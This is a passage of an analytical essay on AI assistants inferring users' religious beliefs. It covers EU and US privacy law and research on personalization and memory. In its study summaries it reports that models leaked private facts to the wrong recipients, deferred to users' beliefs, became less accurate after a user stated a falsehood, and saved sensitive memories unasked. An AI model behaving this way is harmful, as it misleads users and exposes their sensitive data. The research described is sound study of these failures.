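Meta's promise can be tested in principle, but an ad for a prayer app could also come from a page the user liked or a friend's activity. Naidu found that Meta's revised privacy policy no longer details what information Facebook uses to choose ads or what shapes a user's feed, which makes test results harder to interpret.

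OpenAI's rules change often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists a revision in August, ten weeks before the one in October. Anyone testing whether models follow the rules therefore has to check which version applied, which is easier because OpenAI keeps older versions online. The company also admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, so a failed test may reflect a fault OpenAI already knows about.

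OpenAI's own test, described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), uses a set of scenarios to measure how well models follow the Spec. OpenAI reports that newer models do better, though it attributes a small part of the improvement to testing older models against more recent rules. It released the scenarios in March 2026, seven months before it added the section on memory and context.

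In 2025, Ahmed Ahmed and other outside researchers built SpecEval, an audit that turned more than 100 statements from companies' published rules into test prompts. They gave the prompts to 16 models from six developers, used language models to judge the answers, and found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. This is good evidence that companies' models don't always follow their published rules, but the audit didn't test whether models tailor advice to a user's religion based on months of remembered conversations.

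An outsider could run such a test with three sets of accounts. They would request a month of recipes for meals before dawn and after sunset from the first set, request a month of ordinary recipes from the second, and make no request from the third. Weeks later, they would ask the same question about a father and a care home from every account. The second set is needed because stored recipes might change the answer even if they suggest nothing about religion.

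Suppose the assistant put help at home first in 70 of 100 answers to the fasting accounts and 50 of 100 answers to the accounts with ordinary recipes. If the fasting recipes made no difference, a gap that large would appear by chance less than 1% of the time. The auditor could also count how many answers to the fasting accounts mentioned the recipes or asked about the user's commitments. If very few did, the assistant would be tailoring its advice without telling the user, which OpenAI's rules on sensitive assumptions are supposed to prevent.

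## European and American law on inferred beliefs

An audit like this could show that OpenAI's models break OpenAI's rules, but the company can change those rules at any time. Privacy law is harder to change and carries penalties. The European Union's main privacy statute is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 and governs what organisations may do with information about identifiable people.

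### A general ban with exceptions

Article 9 of the GDPR bans processing "special categories" of personal data. These include data revealing religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, ethnic origin or trade union membership, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Processing means almost anything an organisation can do with data, including collecting, storing, combining and using it, even if no human reads it. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

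The ban has ten exceptions, and two matter most for assistants. The first is explicit consent to a specified purpose. The user has to express this consent, for example by ticking a box next to a statement about religious data, and a company can't infer it from continued use of its product. The second covers data that people have manifestly made public themselves. A bishop's religion would qualify, but a faith that a user describes in a private chat does not.

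A narrower exception lets churches and other non-profit religious bodies process data about their members and regular contacts. A parish could therefore find it easier than OpenAI to run a chatbot that remembers its members' beliefs.

Companies often justify processing ordinary data under Article 6 by saying that they need it to fulfil a contract, or that they have a "legitimate interest", meaning a good reason that the person's own interests don't outweigh. Article 9, which covers special-category data, has no exception for either justification. The law firm Matheson explains in *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"* that a company processing such data needs a lawful basis under both articles.

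### A partner's name

The GDPR clearly covers a stated belief. In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20), decided in August 2022, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered information that reveals something sensitive only by inference.

Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests, including the name of any spouse or partner, and its ethics commission published the declarations online. One such head, known in the case as OT, filed no declaration and challenged the sanction the commission imposed. The Lithuanian court asked the CJEU whether the publication rule was compatible with EU data law, and whether Article 9 applied to data that could indirectly disclose something sensitive. Van Bael & Bellis' *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* explains that the second question arose from a concern that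 a partner's name could reveal a person's sexual orientation.

The CJEU held that Article 9 applied. A name isn't sensitive in itself, but anyone who reads that a man's partner is called Jonas can infer the man's sexual orientation. Article 9 protects data "revealing" religious beliefs but data "concerning" sexual orientation, and "concerning" could imply a more direct link. The judges rejected that reading because, according to the law firm Wiggin, it would treat some types of sensitive data differently from others. The holding is especially secure for religion, since "revealing" already suggests that inferences count.

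The judgment doesn't settle how likely the deduction has to be. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* predicted a significant impact on organisations that process personal data. A surname, a halal grocery order and a day off for Yom Kippur can all be evidence of a person's religion. In *Lindenapotheke*, a 2024 case about an online pharmacy, the CJEU held that orders for medicines are health data even when it is only probable that the customer will take them. By the same reasoning, a request for a month of meals before dawn and after sunset could count as religious data, even though the user might be cooking for a Muslim spouse.

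### Mixed data and wrong guesses

The CJEU went further in July 2023 in case C-252/21, *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*. Germany's competition authority had objected that people could use Facebook only if they let Meta combine their Facebook data with records of what they did on other websites and apps. Some of those sites concerned sensitive subjects such as religion or health.

The court held that Article 9 applies if the combined data can reveal a sensitive characteristic of the user or someone else. It doesn't matter whether the information is correct or whether the company was trying to obtain it. So if an assistant noted that an atheist was Muslim, its developer couldn't avoid Article 9 by pointing out that the note was wrong.

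If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time, the ban covers the whole set unless an exception applies, even if most of the data is harmless. A chat history is a good example, since it may include one message about confession among a hundred about spreadsheets.

The CJEU also interpreted the two main exceptions narrowly. Visiting a website doesn't make a person's interest in it public. Clicking a "like" button does so only if the user has knowingly chosen settings that show the click to an unlimited number of people. Users can validly consent to processing by a dominant company such as Meta, but they must be free to refuse processing that the service doesn't need and still use the service. The company may have to offer them an equivalent version without that processing, if necessary for an appropriate fee. The court doubted that Facebook needed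 to personalise content to provide a social network. It would probably also doubt a claim that religious tailoring is essential to an AI assistant.

### The digital omnibus

A leaked draft of the European Commission's "digital omnibus", a package of proposed changes to EU data and AI law, would have undone much of this by limiting special-category data to data that directly reveals a sensitive characteristic. A saved note that a user is Muslim would still have counted, but the fasting recipes probably wouldn't have. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws* calls this the most controversial proposal in the leak and reports that the Commission deleted it from the official version. Brandstätter (2025), in *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*, also reported the deletion on 19 November 2025, the day the Commission published the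 package.

The data part of the omnibus isn't law yet. The member states agreed their position in the Council of the EU on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and expects the European Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027. Members of the Parliament have much to debate before then, since noyb's *Ranking* (2026) covers more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy provisions. The Council and the Parliament must then negotiate a common text.

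The Council wants a new exception for AI, without changing what counts as sensitive. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that the exception would allow sensitive data in training data only if it was there incidentally. Companies that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the system's outputs and away from third parties. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) supports an exception. The case for one is strongest for training, because nobody can remove every mention of a person's faith from billions of web pages in advance.

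The exception would do little to permit religious tailoring. In *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*, a working paper from April 2026, the presidency of the Council of the EU describes it as covering the development and operation of AI, but only where a company doesn't initially intend to process sensitive data. A company that designs its assistant to adapt advice to users' religious beliefs intends to process such data from the start. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that a draft from May would also have excluded from the exception any data collected through prompts, which would include everything a user types.

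The Council's position also states that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. In April the presidency wanted to leave this out, arguing that regulators already accepted it. The Austrian campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), calls the change "digital expropriation" and argues that it would generally put AI companies' profits above people's right to data protection. KIberblick reads the text more mildly, since companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned, who would keep a right to object. The dispute matters less for religion than for other data, because legitimate interest satisfies only Article 6.

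### One answer

Under current law, a company needs an exception to process a user's religious data. The legal position depends on whether the assistant uses a belief in one answer, saves it, or helps to sell advertising with it.

A user who asks for help telling his imam that he will miss Friday prayers reveals his religion before the model infers anything. The company processes special-category data as soon as it receives his message. He plainly wants the company to use that data, but his consent is implied, not explicit. On a strict reading, the company can lawfully help him only if it obtained his explicit consent beforehand, perhaps when he signed up. Without that consent, the assistant would have to turn him away, which few people would want.

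A company could cite some precedent to argue for a more flexible reading. In *GC and Others* (2019), the CJEU considered search engines, which can't check every page for sensitive facts before listing it. The court held that Article 9 applies to them, but in practice only once a person asks them to remove a link. A court in Cologne relied on that reasoning in May 2025, when it refused to stop Meta from training AI on public posts from Facebook and Instagram. The argument works much better for strangers mentioned in training data than for a user's own messages, because an assistant's developer can easily ask its users for consent.

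Another approach depends on what the company does with the clue. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data regulator, has advised that an educated guess isn't special-category data unless the organisation uses it to treat someone differently. A shop could keep a list of customers' surnames without holding special-category data, unless it used the surnames to send Diwali offers to Hindus. Under this test, an assistant that only answered the request for recipes would not be processing religious data, but it would be if it later ranked the care home last because of that request.

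The British test is more practical and matches what people fear about inference, but it is hard to reconcile with C-252/21, in which the CJEU held that a company's aims don't matter. British courts can depart from that judgment because the United Kingdom has left the EU, but Irish and German courts can't. EU regulators could still decide to pursue only the companies that act on what they infer, but a company couldn't count on that.

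### A saved note

If an assistant saves the note "user is Muslim", that note is clearly special-category data, whether the user stated the belief or the model guessed it, and the company needs explicit consent to keep it. A switch labelled "memory" may not be enough if the text beside it doesn't mention sensitive information, because consent has to be informed and specific.

The vaguer note "wanted meals for before dawn and after sunset" is more likely to be disputed, though under C-184/20 it probably counts as special category data too. Even if it didn't, other parts of the GDPR would apply. Companies must collect data for specified purposes and not reuse it for incompatible ones, and using a request for recipes in advice about a father looks like a new purpose. They must also keep data accurate and up to date. Users can ask to see what a company holds about them and have errors corrected,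 which would help someone who has left the Church since the assistant recorded that she went to Mass. These rights help much less when an inference affects an answer but leaves no record.

The woman who asks how to talk to her brother about his return to Orthodox Judaism can't consent for him. The GDPR exempts people who use data for purely personal purposes, so she doesn't violate it by asking, but the exemption doesn't cover the company. If the assistant saves his religion in her memory notes, the company has no obvious exception to rely on.

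### An advert

Of the three uses, only advertising is subject to an EU ban that consent can't lift. Under Article 26 of the Digital Services Act, online platforms may not show people ads based on profiling that uses special-category data. Profiling means using automated processing to evaluate someone's personal characteristics. If Facebook worked out that a user was Muslim and showed them an ad for a halal grocer on that basis, the ad would be unlawful even if the user had consented.

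But the Act defines an "online platform" as a service that stores information from its users and spreads it to the public, as Facebook and Instagram do. A private conversation with ChatGPT isn't spread to anyone, so the ban may not cover ads that appear beside it. A company that showed such ads would still need explicit consent under the GDPR. Because the ban covers Facebook and Instagram, Meta has a stronger legal reason than some of its competitors to be careful with conversations about religion. This may help explain why it left the EU out when it began using conversations for personalisation.

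Neither the ban nor Meta's own promise covers posts or groups that a platform recommends without being paid to. The GDPR would still apply to the data used for those recommendations, and the largest platforms must offer a version of their feeds that doesn't use profiling.

### Is a moral opinion a philosophical belief?

All of this assumes that the data reveals a protected belief. Catholicism and humanism clearly qualify. The belief that it is wrong to put a parent in a care home is harder to classify, because the GDPR doesn't define "philosophical beliefs".

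Some borrow a test for what counts as a belief from British employment law. In *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009), a tribunal considered whether the law protected a man from discrimination at work over his convictions about climate change. It held that a protected philosophical belief must be genuine, serious and coherent, concern a weighty aspect of human life, be compatible with human dignity, and be more than an opinion based on the information currently available. A later tribunal accepted ethical veganism. Under this test, a pacifist's convictions would probably qualify, but a view about one family's care arrangements might not.

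The German version of the GDPR supports the same reading. It refers to *weltanschauliche Überzeugungen*, convictions that belong to a worldview, which suggests a general outlook on life rather than a position on one question. All language versions of an EU law have equal authority, so the German wording is evidence of what the law means.

The argument for a broader reading is that employment law and data law have different purposes. A tribunal that recognises a belief gives an employer duties towards an employee, which is a reason to be selective. The GDPR is meant to stop organisations from exploiting what they know about people, and they could exploit a strong moral opinion as easily as a creed. The CJEU has also interpreted Article 9 broadly whenever it has had to choose, though it hasn't ruled on this point.

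Whether a moral opinion counts as a philosophical belief may matter less than it seems, because the opinion can be evidence of something the law clearly protects. A user who thinks that contraception is always wrong is quite likely to be Catholic, and someone's score for authority or purity on a moral questionnaire could help to predict their politics. Under C-184/20, a company might therefore need an exception to process the opinion even if it isn't a philosophical belief. On this view, a user's opinion that adult children should look after their parents would remain unprotected, since people of every faith and none hold it, even though it would be the most useful opinion for an assistant to know when advising on a care home.

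### What the AI Act bans

The GDPR regulates the data used to produce advice but not the quality of the advice. The EU's AI Act comes closer to regulating quality, and its bans have applied since February 2025. When the EU amended the Act in 2026, it kept the main provisions and added a ban on apps that create fake nude images, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). Companies that break the bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

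The ban on manipulation applies only if a system meets all of several conditions. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, causing them to make a decision they otherwise would not have made. That decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The distortion can be either the aim or the effect, so a company can't escape the ban simply by denying that it intended the result.

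Most religious tailoring would fall well short of this. Suppose a user asks about care for their father, and the assistant lists paid home care first because it thinks the user is Muslim, without telling them why. The user may choose differently as a result, but an honest guess is hardly a manipulative technique, and good care at home doesn't cause the father significant harm. The case would be much stronger if a home-care company had paid for the recommendation, the assistant used the Quran to make the user feel guilty about the alternatives, and the father needed nursing that was only available in a home.

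A second ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. Religion isn't listed, but religious minorities appear in the Act's preamble as an example of people whose situation may make them vulnerable. The ban could therefore protect an isolated member of a small sect better than a member of a national church. It applies only if the system also distorts the person's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

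The Act also prohibits systems that sort individual people by their biometric data to infer their religious or philosophical beliefs, among other characteristics. Biometric data comes from technical processing of features of someone's body or behaviour, such as the shape of a face or the sound of a voice, so it does not include what a person writes. The ban would cover a camera system that guessed shoppers' religions from their faces, but not an assistant that guessed a user's religion from recipes. An assistant with a voice mode could fall under the ban if it inferred religion from how someone spoke instead of from the words.

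### California, Colorado and the rest of the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and in 2024 it barred the successor to X-Mode, the broker that received Muslim Pro's location data, from selling data on visits to sensitive places, including places of worship. Otherwise, people's protection depends mostly on their state. California and Colorado have both dealt with inferences directly, in quite different ways:

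| | European Union | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs covered | Religious and philosophical | Religious and philosophical | Religious |
| What a company may do by default | Nothing, unless an exception applies | Use the data until the consumer limits this | Nothing without consent, with a narrow exception for inferences |
| Whether the purpose of inferring matters | No | Yes | Yes |

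California's Consumer Privacy Act treats an inference as personal information if a business uses it to build a profile of a consumer's characteristics, preferences or attitudes. In 2022 the state's attorney general confirmed that consumers who ask what a business knows about them are entitled to see such inferences, including those the business generated itself or drew from public records. A later amendment clarified that personal information can exist inside an AI system capable of outputting it. A user could therefore ask to see a saved profile with the entry "probably Muslim".

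Information that reveals religious or philosophical beliefs is also "sensitive", which gives Californians a right to limit its use to what they would reasonably expect from the service. But they have to exercise that right themselves, and it doesn't cover sensitive information that a business collects or processes for purposes other than inferring a consumer's characteristics. OpenAI says it doesn't process sensitive data to infer such characteristics. This closely follows the law's wording, and it reads more like a statement that the right to limit doesn't apply than a promise about how ChatGPT gives advice.

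Colorado's rules address silent inference more directly. They define a sensitive data inference as one that a company draws from personal data and uses to indicate a characteristic such as religious belief. In the rules' example, location data showing a visit to a mosque becomes sensitive when a company uses it to infer the visitor's religion. The company generally needs consent before doing this.

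The exception is for brief and obvious uses. A company can make a sensitive inference about someone over 13 without consent if the purpose would be obvious to a reasonable consumer and it uses the data for no other purpose. It must also delete the data and the inference within 24 hours of completing that purpose, and may not share them with anyone, including its own contractors. An assistant that left pork off a list of nacho toppings because the user had just mentioned fasting would meet the first condition. But most assistants would fail the deletion requirement because they keep chat histories for longer than a day, and many would break the ban on sharing because they run on another company's servers. Using the recipes months later in advice about a care home would fail every condition except perhaps the ban on sharing.

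Colorado therefore treats a passing inference differently from a stored one, which the GDPR does not do. The weakness of Colorado's law is that it omits philosophical beliefs, so a company might not need consent to guess that someone is a humanist or a pacifist. Maryland's law is stricter in another respect. Companies there may process sensitive data, including data revealing religious beliefs, only when strictly necessary for a product or service the consumer has requested, and they may not sell it even with consent.

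Laws written specifically for chatbots mostly address issues other than inferred beliefs. California's law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026 and covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Their operators must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise, follow a protocol for conversations about suicide, and take extra precautions with children. The law doesn't require them to tell users what the chatbot has inferred about them.

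Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots is more relevant. It bars suppliers from using what a person types to decide which products to advertise, other than the chatbot itself, or how to present the ads. The rule covers all user input, so nobody has to decide whether a remark about Ramadan or fasting recipes is religious. But the law applies only to chatbots that offer something like therapy, so it would not protect someone asking an ordinary assistant about a father and a care home.

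## Where a boundary could be drawn

Where the law lets a company process a user's beliefs, the company still has to decide when its assistant should use them in advice. Researchers have proposed ways to detect when a model tailors its answers, judge whether it should, and show users the model's assumptions about them.

### The colour of a football

If someone asks "What color is a football?", the American spelling suggests the answer is brown. If they write "colour", they probably mean a soccer ball, which is traditionally black and white. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to explain implicit personalization, the tailoring to unstated traits that LUCid rewards.

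A causal model, a diagram of what influences what, can show how an assistant gets from a user's message to a response. The message contains a question and some cues, such as spelling. The assistant works out what the question means and may also use the cues to guess the user's background. The meaning and any guess then shape the response.

To show that a model personalizes, researchers have to show that the guess makes a difference. If *B* is the guess and *Y* is the response, the model personalizes when there are two backgrounds, *b*₀ and *b*₁, for which

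P(*Y* | do(*B* = *b*₀)) ≠ P(*Y* | do(*B* = *b*₁))

The "do" means that someone sets the guess and leaves everything else alone. If switching the guess from American to British changes how likely the model is to give each answer, the model is personalizing.

Jin and colleagues had no way to find the guess inside a model and set it directly, so they developed a method they call indirect intervention. They rewrite a question in another style without changing its meaning and give both versions to the model. They repeat this for hundreds of questions, then test whether the paired answers differ by more than chance would explain.

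An auditor could use this method for religion by submitting the same question about a care home twice, signed "Mohammed" one time and "Matthew" the other. A phrase like "my imam" is harder to test because it adds to the meaning of the question. If adding the phrase changes the answer, the model may have inferred that the user is Muslim, or it may only have used the information that an imam is involved.

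Jin and colleagues tried the method on three kinds of personalization:

| Case | What differed between the paired messages | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Culture | American or British words and spelling, in 1,650 questions | All seven models adapted their answers |
| Education | Standard American English, African American English or a learner's English, in 518 essay prompts | The researchers found a disparity in one of seven models |
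| Misinformation | Whether the user first stated a true or a false belief about something else | Seven of eight models were less accurate after the false belief |

They consider the first kind helpful, the second wrong and the third mixed, since it may please users but spreads falsehoods. The result for education is less reassuring than it looks. Six of the seven models showed a difference between at least two of the styles at the significance threshold the researchers set, although the gaps were largest in the model they singled out.

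The third case is the closest to religious tailoring. For example, a model might be more likely to give a wrong answer about vaccines after a user said that the earth was flat. GPT-4's accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points. These models are old, but the result shows why an assistant that adapts to a user's beliefs needs to give every user the same facts.

To judge whether personalization is acceptable, Jin and colleagues take a question from each of three schools of ethics:

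- **Consequentialism:** Does the adapted answer do more good than the ordinary one, for whom, and over what period?
- **Deontology**, the ethics of duty: Does using the person's background in this way break a law or regulation? If the product stores the information, who might use it later?
- **Contractualism**, the ethics of what people could agree to: Would people accept the practice after a public discussion, and have users been told about it and asked for consent?

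Leaving pork off a list of nacho toppings passes the test easily. Silently putting the care home last does badly because it helps only if the guess is right, probably breaks European law without explicit consent, and happens without the user's knowledge. The test is less useful when the answers conflict, as they would if a silent guess were correct and lawful but the user would have objected to it. Jin and colleagues recommend deciding case by case and don't say which question should take priority. They also treat duty mainly as obedience to the law, whereas many deontologists would object to secretly steering someone even when it is legal.

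### The same listener, a different purpose

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains more precisely what might be wrong with using a recipe request in advice about a father. *Say Something Else* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that, under this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared.

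Someone can break those terms without sharing the information. Suppose a doctor is also her patient's landlord. If she learns during an appointment that he drinks heavily and refuses to renew his lease because of it, she has misused the information, even though she told no one.

In the care-home case, too, the sender and recipient stay the same. But when the assistant treats mealtimes it was given to suggest recipes as evidence of religion, the kind of information and its purpose change.

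Whether this is a breach depends on people's expectations of an assistant, which are still unsettled. A friend who had cooked for the user during Ramadan would naturally remember it when the user asked about their father, but it would be inappropriate for a shop that had sold the user dates to bring it up. An assistant can resemble either. Xiao and colleagues also note that people often disagree about what counts as a privacy violation. The theory can therefore be used to identify what has changed, but an assistant may have to ask the user whether the change is welcome.

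### Do assistants respect the setting?

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models with memory disclose personal facts only where they belong. Models were asked to write messages on behalf of ten fictional people, with an average of 147 remembered facts about each, to recipients such as a doctor, a landlord or a loan officer. For example, someone's high blood pressure belongs in a message to their doctor but not in one to a financial adviser.

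GPT-5 wrote each message five times. Of the facts it should have withheld from at least one recipient, it revealed 25% to the wrong recipient at least once. It included only 57% of the necessary facts. GPT-4o leaked 15% but included only 44% of the necessary facts. The worst model leaked 69%. When GPT-5 wrote each message once, its leak rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. Telling models to protect privacy made them share nearly everything or nearly nothing.

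GPT-5 also labeled which disclosures were inappropriate, and the researchers kept only the labels that stayed the same when it played people with three different attitudes to privacy. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) points out that much of the published dataset lacks labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce. Religion was not one of the nine subjects covered.

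Training can reduce or increase a model's misuse of personal information. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports a training method that kept a small model's leak rate below 5% after 48 tasks, compared with about 26% for the original model. But *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that training a model to be more helpful could make it reveal private details unprompted, such as mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application. *BenchPreS* likewise found that models that followed users' stored preferences more closely also applied them more often where they didn't belong.

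These tests mostly concern what an assistant tells other people. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, studied how memories affect answers to the user, which is closer to the problem of tailored advice. They gave 18 models short lists of memories, some of them about political, religious and social beliefs, and tested for three kinds of failure:

| Model | Used an irrelevant memory | Deferred to the user's beliefs | Failed to make full use of a helpful memory |
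|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Median of all 18 models | 53% | 98% | 16.5% |

The rates in the first two columns are much higher than an ordinary user would see. The researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and counted a failure if any one of three answers was wrong. But people checked that every example was realistic, and failures fell sharply when the researchers turned the memories off or replaced them with someone else's.

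These failures became less common when Pulipaka and colleagues let models see only memories closely resembling the question. The use of irrelevant memories fell from 50% to zero, and deference fell from 88% to 14%. But the models then failed to make full use of helpful memories 97% of the time, up from 20%. A boundary based only on subject matter would therefore exclude too much, because a fact from one part of life sometimes matters in another. Instructing the models to sort memories by relevance and never treat a user's beliefs as facts worked better.

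### Showing users the guess

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) more or less found and changed a model's guesses about the user's age, gender, education and social class. Jin and colleagues, writing in the same year, thought this was beyond current research. Chen and Wu's team trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read these traits from the numbers inside an open model from Meta as it processed a conversation.

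The researchers then built a dashboard that showed the model's guesses beside the chat, each with a level of confidence. When a user corrected a guess, the system changed the model's internal numbers to match and wrote a new answer, so the user could see how the guess affected the advice. When the researchers set the user's social class to "low", the model stopped offering direct flights to Hawaii and wrote that there were none. When one participant did the same, the model shortened his ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days.

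Nineteen people, most of them students or researchers, tried the dashboard. After six messages, its guesses about their age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Five participants were uncomfortable seeing the guesses, but most wanted to be able to see and change them. Participants tended to trust the chatbot more when it was right about them, and less when they noticed it stereotyping. The dashboard didn't cover religion.

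The method also requires access to a model's internal numbers, so only the developer could offer it for a closed model such as ChatGPT. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that needs only a user's chat history. It extracts facts from old messages, uses a language model to draw conclusions from them, and links each conclusion to the messages behind it. A user can see, for example, that the conclusion "may feel work pressure while sick" came from a request for help with an email.

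Eighteen regular ChatGPT users rated 215 such conclusions about themselves. On average, they were more curious than distressed, though most were uncomfortable with at least one. Some of these were wrong or distorted. Others were right, but participants wanted them hidden or thought the system didn't need to know them. Participants were much less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps using the conclusions than with the chatbot's own company doing so. The tool showed what a model could infer from their chats, which may differ from what ChatGPT had inferred.

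Other studies suggest that people prefer personalization based on what they choose to tell a system. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 530 people in 52 countries and found that they favoured methods that used their stated preferences or ratings over methods that used demographics, chat history or psychological profiles. Training a model on each person's own ratings brought little benefit over training it on everyone's combined ratings, and both made the model more sycophantic.

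People also think fewer facts about a user should affect an answer than models do. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) asked people and models which facts about a user should affect the answer to a particular request. People chose about 20% of the facts, and models chose 40% to 60%. Even when models received only the facts people had chosen, readers judged 54.6% of the personalized answers to be no better than generic ones. But the readers were judging on behalf of strangers, and might have wanted more or less personalization for themselves.

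Many of the facts were also doubtful. In over half the cases where annotators were unsure about a fact, the model had inferred a lasting trait from little evidence, such as deciding that someone was learning French because they had once asked for a translation. An assistant makes the same mistake when it infers a user's religion from a month of recipes.

None of these studies included a question about whether people want an assistant to use religious beliefs it has inferred. The findings support showing users what the assistant has inferred and relying on what users state, but they don't show how believers would weigh privacy against better advice.

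### Six questions

The evidence supports a rule built on six questions:

| Question | Tailoring is easier to justify if | Tailoring is harder to justify if |
|---|---|---|
| Did the user state the belief, or did the assistant infer it? | The user stated it | The assistant inferred it |
| Is the belief relevant to this request? | A good answer would differ for someone who held it | The answer would be equally good without it |
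| Does it change the framing or the substance? | It changes an example or adds an option | It removes, demotes or argues against an option |
| Can the user see that the assistant used it? | The answer makes this clear | The user sees only the result |
| Does the product store it? | It lasts for one conversation, or the user asked the product to keep it | The product keeps it without the user's knowledge |
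| Can the user correct it? | The user can do so before relying on the advice | The user doesn't know there is anything to correct |

If a belief isn't relevant to a request, the assistant should leave it out, even if the user stated it. If the belief is relevant and the user stated it, the assistant can use it in both the framing and the substance of its answer, as long as the user can tell that it has. Being open about this needn't make the answer worse. Zhang and colleagues found that readers rated personalized answers almost the same whether or not the answers explicitly mentioned a fact about the user.

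When an assistant has only inferred a relevant belief, it can add something that would help if the guess is right and do little harm if it is wrong, such as a sentence about interest-free loans. It should not use an unchecked guess to remove or demote an option that could matter to the user. Leaving pork off nachos is usually acceptable, because that option rarely matters much and a user who wants it can easily say so.

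An assistant also shouldn't save an unconfirmed guess about a user's religion to memory. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved about people who donated their data. Only 4% followed an explicit request to remember something. About 7% contained special-category data, most often about health, and 54% of participants had at least one such memory. These figures are approximate because a language model did the labelling and agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time. But they suggest that ChatGPT often saved sensitive facts without being asked, contrary to OpenAI's policy.

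Correction also has to work in practice. *HEAMS* (2026), a set of tests for memory systems, checks whether a system reports its memories completely and accurately, and whether it carries out requests to change or delete them. If a company lets users correct a religious label, its system should be able to pass both checks.

### When asking is better than guessing

An assistant that has inferred a relevant belief can act on its guess, ask the user or give a generic answer. A simple calculation can illustrate how the choice depends on the stakes. Let *p* be the probability that the guess is right, *B* the benefit of advice that fits the user's beliefs, *C* the harm from a wrong guess, and *q* the burden of asking, with a generic answer valued at zero.

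Acting on the guess is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* on average. If the user answers truthfully and the assistant then gives advice that fits, asking is worth *B* − *q*. Asking is therefore better than guessing when

*q* < (1 − *p*)(*B* + *C*)

Suppose that a guess about a user's commitments has an 80% chance of being right, that good tailoring is worth 1 unit, and that a wrong guess does 3 units of harm. Guessing then has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, while asking gives the full 1 unit minus the burden of the question. The assistant should therefore ask unless asking would use up at least four fifths of the benefit, which one short question would rarely do.

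| Chance that the guess is right | Value of acting on the guess | Ask instead of guessing if asking costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 95% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 99% | 0.96 | 0.04 |

With these values, a guess that is less than 75% likely to be right is worse than a generic answer. Below that threshold, the assistant should ask only if the question's burden is smaller than the benefit of 1, and otherwise answer generically. At 99%, even a slightly annoying question may not be worth asking. With nachos, the harm is also small, which lowers the threshold further.

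The calculation does not count intrusion as a wrong. A user may resent an assistant for working out their religion even if it guesses correctly and gives good advice, yet the formula treats that case as a success. The formula also assumes that a wrong guess harms everyone equally, but someone who has escaped a strict church may suffer far more than average. *p* has to be the chance that the advice fits this user's conscience, which is lower than the chance that the assistant guessed the user's religion correctly.

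### The care home under each rule

A company couldn't fully enforce a flat ban on inference, because an assistant can hardly help a user write to "my imam" without treating the user as probably Muslim. Such a ban still looks like the safest rule.

Removing clues from a user's text makes inference less accurate but doesn't prevent it. In *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) rewrote Reddit-style posts to remove clues that the writer's purpose didn't require. A model's accuracy at inferring eight personal traits fell from 65% to 35%. A ban on acting on inferences would be more realistic, because auditors could test it with pairs of questions that differ only in such clues.

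Under a ban, the assistant would give the care-home user the same answer it gives everyone. That is much better than recommending care at home without disclosing that it inferred the user's religion from some recipes. But if the generic answer left out religious duty, as critics of the secular default complain, a devout user would have to bring it up themselves.

The assistant could be required to ask about the user's commitments before giving advice. This respects the user's choice, but someone exhausted by caring for a parent may not want to answer questions before getting any help. An assistant that asked before answering every personal question would also soon become tiresome and collect a lot of sensitive information.

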